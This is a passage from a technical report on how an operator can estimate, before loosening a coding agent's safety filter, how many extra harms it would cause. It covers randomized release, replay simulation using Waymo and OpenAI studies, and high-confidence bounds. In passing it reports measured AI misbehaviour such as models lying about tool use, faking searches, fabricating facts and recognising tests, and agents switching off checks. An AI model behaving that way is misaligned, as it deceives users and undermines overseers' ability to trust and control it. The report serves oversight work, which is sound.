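The older methods also failed for reasons other than session length. The logging agents always gave their most likely response, so the logs did not cover other responses. Fitted Q-evaluation needs the evaluated agent's probability for every possible action, which the agents did not provide. The study instead assumed that the agent would choose the action with the best predicted score, so it was a poor test of fitted Q-evaluation.

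The world model is a learned imitation of the environment. A simulated session works as follows:

1. An encoder turns an observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers.
2. An adapter converts these numbers into a form that the evaluated agent can read, and the agent chooses an action.
3. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise, starts with random numbers and refines them into a prediction of the next observation.
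4. Other small networks predict the reward and whether the session is over. If it is not, the agent acts again.

The estimate is usually an average over 32 simulated sessions. The model predicts each observation as a whole, which avoids the errors that build up when a model writes an observation word by word, but errors can still build up from one step to the next.

The method also steers its predictions toward observations that would lead the evaluated agent to take actions to which it assigns high probability. Without this steering, the correlation on WebShop fell from 0.90 to 0.30. But a real website's response to a click does not depend on what the agent will do later, so the steering could distort the sessions. The paper says the underlying formula can recover the evaluated agent's sessions exactly, but this is wrong in general because the formula never divides by the logging agent's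 probabilities. If the logging agent splits two actions 90/10 and the evaluated agent splits them 50/50, the formula gives 90/10.

The correlation of +0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the six configurations have only five versions to rank, and the 95% interval for one of them runs from −0.91 to +1.00. The versions are also easy to rank, since more random actions usually mean a lower score. In those five configurations, ranking the versions by their share of random actions gives an average correlation of about 0.95 and does at least as well as the world model in each one.

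An operator also can't read the estimates as rates. The true scores for these five configurations were between 0 and 0.25, while the estimates were between 0.36 and 0.79. For one ALFWorld agent, the true score fell from 0.25 to 0 as its actions became more random, but the estimate fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. A company with a limit of 200 extra harms can't tell from a ranking whether it would exceed that limit.

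### When only the safeguard changes

In that study the agents changed, but the company in the running example changes only the filter. The agent's probabilities therefore cancel, so the company doesn't need to know them. The filter's decisions outside the band cancel too.

A step therefore has a weight other than 1 only when the agent proposes a call in the band. If a session has 200 calls and the only one in the band ran under a 5% release, the session has a weight of 20. The number of calls in the band matters, not the length of the session. Since 2% of the company's calls are in the band, a session of 50 calls contains one on average.

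To keep this advantage, the company should not update the agent's model or instructions at the same time as the filter. If it does, every step can have a weight other than 1.

Some sessions contain several calls in the band. If a session has three and the company makes a separate random draw to decide whether to release each one, the session has a weight of $20^3 = 8{,}000$ when all three run.

### Releasing by call or by session

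The company can avoid this by making one random draw per session. With a probability of 5%, the filter allows every call in the band during that session; otherwise it blocks them all. A released session then has a weight of 20, however many such calls it contains.

Suppose that in 2,000 sessions a month, the agent proposes three calls in the band, which switch off a check, rewrite a configuration file and restart a service. For simplicity, assume that it proposes all three even after a block. In 2% of these sessions, the service would break if all three calls ran, but not if the filter blocked any of them. The looser filter would then cause 40 such harms a month.

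| | Separate draw for each call | One draw per session |
|---|---|---|
| Calls released per month | 300 | 300 |
| Sessions per month in which all three run | 0.25 | 100 |
| Weight of such a session | 8,000 | 20 |
| Expected harms per month during the trial | 0.005 | 2 |
| Standard error of the monthly estimate | 566 | 28 |

With separate draws, about 285 sessions a month contain at least one released call, but almost all of them also contain a blocked call. The looser filter would never block that call, so these sessions get a weight of zero.

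Separate draws cause fewer harms per month only because they almost never test the dangerous combination. They would take about 420 months to estimate the 40 harms as precisely as the session draw does in one month, and they would cause about two harms in that time, the same as the session draw. So for harms like these, the two designs give about the same information per harm, but the session draw gives it much sooner.

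The company could instead weight each released call by 20 and ignore the other calls in the session, as in the single-decision estimates. This measures the effect of releasing one call while the filter still blocks most of the others, so it would miss nearly all of the 40 harms. If the estimate of 160 came from separate draws, adding the 40 would bring the total to 200, the company's limit.

Separate draws work well when each call does harm independently of the others. If 0.8% of these 6,000 calls would do harm on their own, either design causes 2.4 harms a month on average and has a standard error of about 30. The session draw does worse if harms cluster within sessions, as in the earlier example where harms came in pairs. Separate draws also make it easier to tell which call caused a harm, because the other calls in the session are usually blocked.

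The session draw is usually the better choice for a decision about the whole filter, because it tests the sessions that the looser filter would produce, including what the agent tries next after a risky call succeeds. But one released session might run dozens of risky calls in a row. The company could cap the number of releases per session, but the results would then apply only to a filter with the same cap. If the company counts harmful sessions instead of individual harms, it can also stop each released session at the first harm without affecting the estimate.

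Sessions that work on the same files are not independent either, because a configuration file changed in one session can break a service in the next. The company should then draw once per project, which leaves fewer independent cases.

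## Replaying and simulating what would have happened

Reweighting can only use calls that ran, so the operator must first release some risky calls. Counterfactual simulation avoids this. The analyst starts from the logged moment when the safeguard acted and simulates what would have happened if it had not. The company could do this for all 20,000 blocked calls in the released band without harming anyone. The method also uses no importance weights, so sessions with several released calls pose no special problem.

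The drawback is that any mistake in the simulator goes straight into the forecast, and a longer log doesn't help. Starting from a real moment limits the damage, because the simulator only has to supply what came after the block. (The learned world model in the previous section had to generate whole sessions.)

Waymo and OpenAI have both published forecasts of this kind and real outcomes to compare them with. Waymo simulated what its self-driving cars would have done without a safety driver. OpenAI simulates how a new model would answer its users.

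### Waymo's takeovers

While Waymo was testing its cars, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. The operator was a safeguard, like the company's filter, and each takeover hid what the software would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, estimated these missing outcomes for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019. They treated each takeover as follows:

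1. Start a simulation with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and give the driving software the recorded sensor data. The simulation covers a few seconds and shows where the car would have gone.
2. Check whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it doesn't, count no contact.
3. If the paths overlap, work out how the other person would have reacted. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so the recording shows that car passing through the spot where Waymo's car would have been. A model of human reactions replaces the recorded path with one in which the driver brakes or swerves after a realistic delay.
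4. Compare the paths again. If they still meet, estimate how severe the impact would be from its speed and angle and from what the car hit.

For step 1, Schwall and colleagues used the software version that was driving at the time. Waymo had used these takeovers to improve later versions, which would have done misleadingly well on them. An operator that retrains its agent on blocked calls and then replays those calls has the same problem.

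In the simulation, 27 takeovers ended in contact. Another 20 contacts really happened, but two of these would have been worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted them as simulated. This gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
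| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Of these, severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |

An operator can do little when someone drives into the back of a stopped car, so most of the rear-end contacts really happened. At intersections the operator can often brake in time, and 14 of the 15 crossing or turning contacts occurred only in the simulation. Counting only real contacts would have suggested that intersections were hardly a problem, because a log recorded under a safeguard contains the least information about the harms the safeguard is best at preventing.

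The results depend on how the simulation models other people. One of the five severe simulated crashes involved a driver on the wrong side of the road at night. In the simulation, Waymo's car stops completely and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If they had assumed that the driver would swerve in time, the simulation would have shown no crash.

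Schwall and colleagues' model also gives every road user a single fixed reaction to a given situation, although they note that a real driver might be distracted at the critical moment. Leaving out distraction could make the estimated total much too low. The 27 takeovers that led to simulated contact were less than 0.1% of all takeovers, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If each of the others had a 0.1% chance of ending in contact because someone wasn't paying attention, the model would miss about 27 more contacts. They suggest using probabilities instead of fixed reactions. For an agent, this means replaying each call several times with the agent's usual randomness. Always using the agent's most likely response would miss any harm that follows from a less likely one.

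### What happened without safety drivers

The 47 contacts come to 7.7 per million miles. In *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues later examined Waymo's first million miles with nobody behind the wheel and found 20 contacts, none with a reported injury.

Waymo also keeps a public safety data hub, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It reports that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed happened 0.29 times per million miles overall and 0.30 times per million miles in Phoenix.

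| Per million miles | Forecast from 2019 | Driverless record |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 7.7 | 20 (first million miles) |
| Crashes severe enough to set off an airbag | 1.3 | 0.30 (Phoenix, to June 2026) |

The forecast was much too low for contacts in general and more than four times too high for severe crashes. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain either gap. But neither gap tells us how good the simulator was, because too much else changed:

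- The forecast covers one part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The first million driverless miles were in parts of both California and Arizona.
- The 2019 cars were Chrysler Pacifica minivans. Waymo later added a different car, the Jaguar I-PACE.
- The forecast describes the software of 2019. Waymo has improved it since, partly by studying those takeovers, and the data hub combines all the versions that have driven without an operator.
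- Most contacts are trivial. Schwall and colleagues expected no injury in 30 of their 47, and they counted cases such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Of the 20 driverless contacts, only two were comparable to the crashes in a national database of police-reported collisions in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The number of small bumps probably depends heavily on how crowded the streets are.
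- The simulation had to assume when an airbag would deploy, for example when a frontal impact changed a vehicle's speed by at least 10 mph. The data hub counts only real deployments.

Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, likewise warn that the two datasets differ in the kind of driving they cover and in whether they include simulated contacts. They expect a developer to rely on simulation and supervised driving before it removes the operator, and more on observed outcomes afterward.

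A software company is in a better position to check its forecast because it can leave the agent unchanged for the first month after loosening the filter and count harms by the same definition as before.

### OpenAI's replayed conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the behavior of a new model before releasing it:

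1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, using an automated audit, and add any that turn up to the list of things to count.
4. Have a grader model count each kind of misbehavior. Its rate among the simulated replies is the forecast.
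5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and false claims about using tools.

Replaying conversations also makes a test harder for a model to detect, and a model that detects a test might behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the sessions in each group of standard tests.

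The main trial was on GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the methods it used for comparison, and both corrections made its own method look less impressive.

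### How accurate the forecasts were

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
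| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had run a search.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, though the largest errors can be roughly ten times that. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

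The direction of the errors matters even more for safety. For GPT-5.4, 9 of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all 9 were too low. Of the other 11 forecasts, some were too high and some were too low.

In 19 of the 20 categories, the actual rate was at most about 3.5 times the forecast. If the coding-agent company's simulator were equally accurate, the company would need a forecast below about 57 extra harms a month to be fairly confident of staying under 200, so a forecast of 160 would be far too high.

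The simulation did better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Over three launches, they found 13 cases where the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the usual tests in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation was right for 84% of changes this large.

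An even simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Large changes matter most, as OpenAI points out, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so the overall result is the fairer test.

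This result is less discouraging for a company that wants to loosen a filter, because the company has no previous rate to reuse. The nearest substitute is the harm rate of calls that scored just below 50.

Williams and colleagues also looked into where the errors came from. They used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different software to generate the simulated replies, which it has since fixed.

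Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with older models from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll found that errors with public chats were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents (such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task) than for the rest. An operator of coding agents should therefore replay its own sessions.

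### Simulating an agent's tools

A replayed agent needs tools to do its work, but if it could use real ones, it might cause the harm the operator is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with the newer GPT-5.5. Whenever the agent made a tool call, the simulating model wrote the response. It had four aids:

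- The original session. If the replayed agent made the same call as the original agent, it could get the same result.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, inside a closed-off container. Commands that needed no network or other outside systems could run there for real.
- A database of past tool calls and their results, to show what typical responses look like.
- Read-only access to network services.

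To check how realistic the simulations were, another model compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick out the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation used no aids. When the simulation used all four, the error rate rose to 49.5%, so the model was doing no better than guessing.

A simulator can pass such a test and still miss rare harms. If it turned every harmful outcome into a harmless one, and the harm rate were 0.8%, only 8 sessions in 1,000 would contain the mistake. Even if the judging model caught every one of them, the simulated session would still win 49.6% of the time.

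Comparing rates of misbehavior is more informative. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars." The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with that model's rates after release, so we don't yet know how well the method forecasts the behavior of a new coding agent.

### Replaying a blocked call

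OpenAI's method changes the model and keeps the safeguards. To forecast the effect of a looser filter, the company has to keep the model and change the safeguard, which means altering the procedure:

1. Find every session in which the filter blocked a call in the band, and start from the first such call. OpenAI draws its sample from all conversations because a new model might misbehave anywhere. For the company, 98% of a sample like that would be calls that the change doesn't affect.
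2. Restore the files and settings as they were just before the call. The company can only do this if it saved them, so it should start taking a snapshot at every block well before it needs the forecast.
3. Run the call in the restored copy, and give the agent the result instead of the message that the filter blocked it.
4. Let the same agent carry on to the end of the session, with the filter now blocking only calls that score 70 or above. OpenAI regenerates a single reply, and found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with more. But a coding agent may change a setting early in a session and break a service thirty calls later.
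5. Replay the same sessions with the original filter, and subtract the harms.

The company could skip step 5 and subtract the harms that actually followed the blocks, but then the simulator's errors would affect only one side of the comparison. Suppose running the band would cause 160 harms a month and blocking it causes 80, so the true increase is 80. If the simulator misses a quarter of all harms, the simulated totals are 120 with the looser filter and 60 with the current one. Subtracting the real 80 from 120 gives an increase of 40, half the true number, while subtracting the simulated 60 gives an increase of 60, only a quarter too low.

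A replay that starts from the first blocked call can also find harms that need several released calls. In the earlier example, a service broke only if three calls all ran, and a replay under the looser filter lets all three run. The company should not start a separate replay from each of the three calls and add up the results, because it would count the same broken service more than once.

Step 3 is the hardest. OpenAI's simulator can often copy a result from the original session, but a blocked call has no result to copy. Running the call in the container has the same limits as the sandbox described earlier, and read-only network access won't show what an outside service would have done with any data the call sent it. The company's simulator will therefore probably be less realistic for blocked calls than OpenAI's was for ordinary ones.

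Waymo needed a model of how other drivers react, and the AI company similarly needs to make assumptions about how people react to its agent. A user who sees the agent deleting the wrong folder may stop it, and a colleague may notice a broken service and repair it within minutes. A replay that leaves people out will overstate these harms. It may also miss others, such as harm from a user following the agent's bad advice.

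### Testing the simulator on calls that ran

The company can test the simulator as it would test a sandbox, by replaying calls that the filter allowed and comparing the results with what really happened. It must withhold the recorded result of each call, and anything that came after it, from the simulator, which could otherwise pass the test by copying. The company should also test the simulator on calls that it did not use to improve it.

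If the company replays 500 harmful calls that scored below 50 and the simulator reproduces 375 of the harms, the simulator catches about 75% of such harms, give or take 4 percentage points. The company should also replay harmless calls to measure the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.5%, the simulator would wrongly report about 100 harms in a band of 20,000 calls.

The agent's behavior is random, so a single replay may not match the record even if the simulator is perfect. The company should therefore compare the recorded harm rate with the average over several replays. It should do this separately for each type of call, because a simulator that overstates the danger of deletions and understates the danger of access changes can still get the total right.

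The band contains different kinds of calls, so the company can test the simulator there only on calls released at random from the band. Suppose 8 of the company's 1,000 released calls did harm. The simulator flags 7 calls as harmful, but one is a false alarm, so it caught 6 of the harmful calls and missed 2. Eight harmful calls are too few to measure the simulator's accuracy well, because catching 6 of 8 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

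The same 1,000 calls are more useful for correcting the forecast. The doubly robust formula works with a simulator in place of the fitted outcome model. If the simulator reports 140 harms in the whole band, the corrected estimate is

$$140 + 20 \times (8 - 7) = 160.$$

Random release alone also gave an estimate of 160, with a standard error of 55. With the simulator, only its mistakes on the released calls add to the uncertainty. It made three, and each adds $20 \times 19 = 380$ to the squared standard error, for a total of 1,140. The standard error falls to about 34, compared with about 53 for the fitted model in the earlier example.

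## Turning the estimate into a decision with a high-confidence bound

The company's two estimates, 160 and 140 extra harms a month, are both below its limit of 200, but neither justifies loosening the filter, because either could be too low by chance. If the released band actually caused 240 harms a month, the company would still get an estimate of 160 or less about 15% of the time, because it would see 8 or fewer harms among 1,000 released calls.

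A high-confidence bound allows for this kind of luck. It is an upper limit from a method that gives a figure below the true value in at most a stated share of cases, here 5%. The company should loosen the filter only if this limit is 200 or less.

### Three upper limits for the same 8 harms

The simplest method is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of records, $n$, and the largest value an outcome can take, $b$. If $X_i = w_i Y_i$ is the weighted outcome of record $i$ and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, the upper limit on the harm rate is

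$$\bar X + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The band has 20,000 records with an average of 0.008, and $b$ is 20 because each harm among the released calls counts 20 times. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.181 per call, or about 3,600 harms a month. The limit is high because the inequality allows for outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 20, but nearly all of them are 0. Applying the inequality directly to the 1,000 released calls, whose outcomes are 0 or 1, gives about 930 harms a month.

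The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance, $\hat\sigma^2$. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, apply it to weighted logs in a form equivalent to

$$\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The variance here is about 0.16, so the three terms are 0.0080, 0.0077 and 0.0086, which add up to about 490 harms a month. The last term depends on the largest possible weight, $b$, even if no harm had that weight. With the sloping release probabilities, $b$ is 100, and the month that gave an estimate of 140 has an upper limit of about 1,120.

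When every release has the same weight and each outcome is simply harm or no harm, the company can use the exact binomial bound. This is the harm rate $p$ at which 8 or fewer harms in 1,000 releases would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{1000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{1000-k} = 0.05.$$

The solution is about 1.44%, or 290 harms a month.

| Method | Upper limit (harms a month) | Releases needed to pass at a 0.8% harm rate | Harms among those releases |
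|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, weighted records | 3,600 | 7.5 million | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 490 | 22,000 | 180 |
| Exact binomial | 290 | 7,000 | 56 |

All three limits are above 200, so the company should keep its current filter for now. A less strict standard would hardly help, since the exact limit falls to 200 only if the company accepts a one-in-three chance of error. The log doesn't show that the change is unsafe either, because the matching lower limit is about 80 harms a month.

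### The price of a clear answer

If the harm rate stays at 0.8%, the company needs about seven times as many releases to pass. With 56 harms in 7,000 releases, the exact limit is just under 200. Collecting 7,000 releases takes seven months at a 5% release rate or one month at 35%, and at either rate the 56 harms would actually occur.

Even then, if the true rate is 0.8%, about half of all trials of this size would have more than 56 harms and fail. To have a 90% chance of passing, the company would need about 19,000 releases, which would cause about 155 harms, nearly as many as running the whole band for a month.

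A change needs far fewer releases to pass when its true rate of harm is far below the limit. With 1,000 releases, it can pass with up to 4 harms, which give an upper bound of 183. If the true rate were 0.2%, the change would pass about 95% of the time. So the company may do better to look for a smaller or safer change than to keep testing one that is close to the limit.

### Choosing a change and testing it on separate data

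Looking for a safer change creates another problem, because an operator who picks the best of several options will tend to pick one that was lucky in the log. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deal with this by splitting the data:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded sessions in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
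3. Use the test set to calculate a lower limit on the candidate's performance.
4. Adopt the candidate if this limit is at least as high as the required level. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

Thomas and colleagues calculated the limit in three ways. One was a version of the empirical Bernstein bound from their earlier paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), whose guarantee holds for any sample size. The others were Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which they call "semi-safe" because both rely on assumptions that are reasonable but usually false.

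They tested the method on a small grid world, on Mountain Car, and on a model of online advertising built with data from a large company. On Mountain Car, the guaranteed bound needed 900 recorded runs to find an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. When they repeated the procedure and collected new data from each improved policy, the bootstrap needed as few as 50 runs. The method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, below the 5% allowed, and never in the other two tests. The advertising results come from only 10 trials, though, so they are weak evidence that the error rate there is below 5%.

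These low error rates may not carry over to safeguards. The few very large values in weighted data tend to make a t-test's lower limit on rewards conservative, but not its upper limit on harms. If the company used the common shortcut for a 95% limit, adding 1.645 standard errors to its estimate, 8 harms would give a limit of about 250, compared with 290 from the exact bound. If the true number were just over 200, the company would wrongly approve the change about 13% of the time with the shortcut and 3% with the exact bound.

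Thomas and colleagues' guaranteed bound has the same difficulty. It clips large weighted rewards, and clipping large weighted harms would understate the danger. Counting each harmless call as a reward doesn't solve the problem, because the log has 992 harmless releases with a weight of 20 each. Chance variation in how many calls ran would then raise the standard error from 55 to about 610.

The bootstrap resamples the log with replacement many times and recalculates the estimate each time. Its simplest version uses the 95th percentile of these estimates as the upper limit, which is 260 for the company. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) combined the bootstrap with learned models of the environment and needed far less data than methods based on importance sampling alone. But they point out that bootstrap limits have no guarantee in finite samples, and that a biased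 model can still give the wrong answer however much data there is. The bootstrap also can't produce a kind of harm that the log doesn't contain, so if none of the 20 calls released from the top group did harm, no resample will include a harm from that group.

### Setting a separate limit on harm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend the split-and-test approach to any harm that a user can measure. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behavior, $g$, that is above zero when the behavior is unacceptable, and a chance of error, $\delta$. The algorithm may pursue any other goal, but the solution it returns must satisfy

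$$\Pr(g \le 0) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The company could aim to reduce interruptions, with $g$ equal to the extra harms minus 200. Because the harm limit is separate from this goal, fewer interruptions cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

One of their experiments adjusted insulin doses for type 1 diabetes in a simulator of human metabolism. An ordinary learning algorithm was penalized whenever blood sugar fell too low, yet it often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so across 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. But the method doesn't protect against harms the user didn't think to measure. If the company counts only deleted files, a filter that lets through more leaked passwords could still pass.

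### Keeping the old rule where data are thin

The methods above accept or reject a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead changes the old policy only where the log has enough records. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each situation. If the count is below a minimum, the new policy copies the old one's probability for that action. Among the other actions, it may choose the one that looks best.

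In the month with sloping releases, only the two lowest score groups had more than 500 calls that ran. If the company required at least 500 such calls per group, it could consider loosening the filter for scores from 50 to below 60 and would keep blocking everything higher.

The minimum that the theory requires is far larger. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the SPIBB guarantee to give the number of records needed for each action in each situation:

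$$N = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total outcome, $\zeta$ is the tolerated loss, $\gamma$ is the weight on later steps, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions. For single decisions with four score groups, two actions and a tolerance of one percentage point, the company would need about 2.7 million records for each combination of score group and action. In practice users choose a much smaller minimum by judgment and lose the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on 100,000 generated datasets in each of several environments and found that it beat existing methods on safety and average performance.

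A relaxed version lets the new policy take a rarely seen action less often than the old one, but never more often. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) notes that this version has no theoretical guarantee but did better in benchmarks. The same asymmetry makes sense for a safeguard, where limited data may justify blocking more calls but shouldn't justify allowing more.

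### Trying many thresholds on one log

A 5% chance of error applies to one test. If an operator tests ten unrelated changes that are all slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. If the company tested 20 thresholds, each test would be allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and the upper limit for 8 harms in 1,000 releases would rise from 290 to about 390.

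A company with a few nested thresholds can avoid this by fixing their order in advance. It tests the smallest change first, then the next, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

This doesn't work well with thousands of candidates that have no natural order. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) gives another way to choose among them when several outcomes must stay within limits. The method calculates a bound for each candidate, adds random noise to the bound and to the passing mark, and keeps a short list of those that pass. Because of the noise, changing one record in the log has little effect on which candidates make the list. The selection therefore uses up only a little of the allowed error, and the method can test the short list on the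 same data.

Cho and colleagues tried this on 2,949 rules for deciding which users should get text messages. The goal was to keep more users without raising messaging costs by more than half. With 12,000 records and a guarantee valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable rule 99% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative. SNPL never returned a rule that broke the limits. With 500 or fewer records, up to 44% of the rules returned by data splitting with a large-sample approximation broke a limit, although the allowed error was 10%.

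SNPL has an advantage only when there are many candidates and the evidence about each is weak. In simulated data with a stronger signal and 2,500 candidates, it returned a new policy 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction. The coding-agent company is choosing among only a few thresholds, so testing them in order is simpler and probably better.

### Stopping when the result looks good

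Repeating a test over time causes the same problem. Suppose the true number of extra harms is just over 200, and the company runs a fresh trial of 1,000 releases each month until one passes. Each trial has about a 3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 30%. If the company instead adds each month's data to the earlier data, the chance of a wrong pass grows more slowly, but it still grows.

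Experts can also underestimate how much repeated checks raise the chance of error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh originally wrote that repeating their procedure any number of times would at most double that chance. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to at most $k$ times the original chance for $k$ repetitions. Jagerman and colleagues check after every record whether the new policy's lower limit has reached the old one's upper limit, and switch once it has. But their proof covers only one check at a time, and it treats the new policy as fixed in advance, although their method learns it from the same log.

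Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, solve the problem with a confidence sequence, which is a series of limits that hold together at every sample size. For upper limits $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ this means

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi) \le U_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 0.95.$$

An ordinary bound guarantees this only for a single $t$ chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the company can look at the log every day and loosen the filter as soon as the upper limit falls to 200. The limits are wider than ordinary ones because they must hold whenever the company decides to stop.

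The method also allows the release probabilities to change as data come in, and the mix of cases to drift. But the drift must not depend on earlier actions, and a released call can break this condition by changing files that later sessions use. A company that wants to check the results only four times could instead set the four dates in advance and allow a 1.25% chance of error at each.

### Harms that come in groups

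The exact bound treats released calls as independent. If every harmful session causes two harms, so that the 8 harms came from 4 sessions, the upper limit rises from 290 to about 370. The company should therefore count whole sessions, or whole projects if sessions share files, and use the calculation that matches how it sampled the releases.

Methods for long sessions can have the same weakness. In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) calculate confidence intervals from the visit ratios described earlier instead of multiplied weights. Their analysis treats the recorded steps as independent, and they suggest that it extends to processes where the influence of past events fades quickly. Coding sessions may not work this way, because an early change can do harm much later.

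### A gate for a coding agent's memory

*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that uses a bound of this kind to control changes to a coding agent. The system retrieves notes about earlier bug fixes. A fixed ranking determines which note the agent sees, while a learned ranking runs in the background without affecting anything.

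The learned ranking can move to a small live trial only if it meets several conditions:

- The log contains enough cases that support it.
- Its rate of false matches is below a set maximum.
- A bootstrap lower limit on its doubly robust estimate is better than the current ranking's result by a set margin.
- It responds quickly enough.
- The case is low-risk and doesn't involve code for reinforcement learning or control systems.

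The design sensibly requires more than a good estimate, but the live ranking always picks its top note, so every other note has a propensity of zero and the log doesn't cover it. If the learned ranking prefers one of those notes, the lower limit depends on an unchecked reward model, and counting supporting cases isn't enough to detect this.

Iscan reports that the system made the expected decision on 80% of 200 test cases, both with and without the learning components, and concludes that the evidence does not support using the learned ranking.

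### A decision rule with stages

The company can combine these ideas into a rule that loosens the filter in steps:

1. Before releasing anything, write down the definition of harm, the limit of 200, the allowed chance of error, the order of thresholds and the date of the analysis.
2. Release calls at random with known probabilities, keeping out any that could cause severe or irreversible harm. Wait the agreed time for harms to appear.
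3. Check that every kind of call the new filter would allow had a chance of running.
4. Calculate an upper limit on extra harms for each threshold in order, and stop at the first one above 200.
5. Move to the last threshold that passed. If none passed, keep the current filter.

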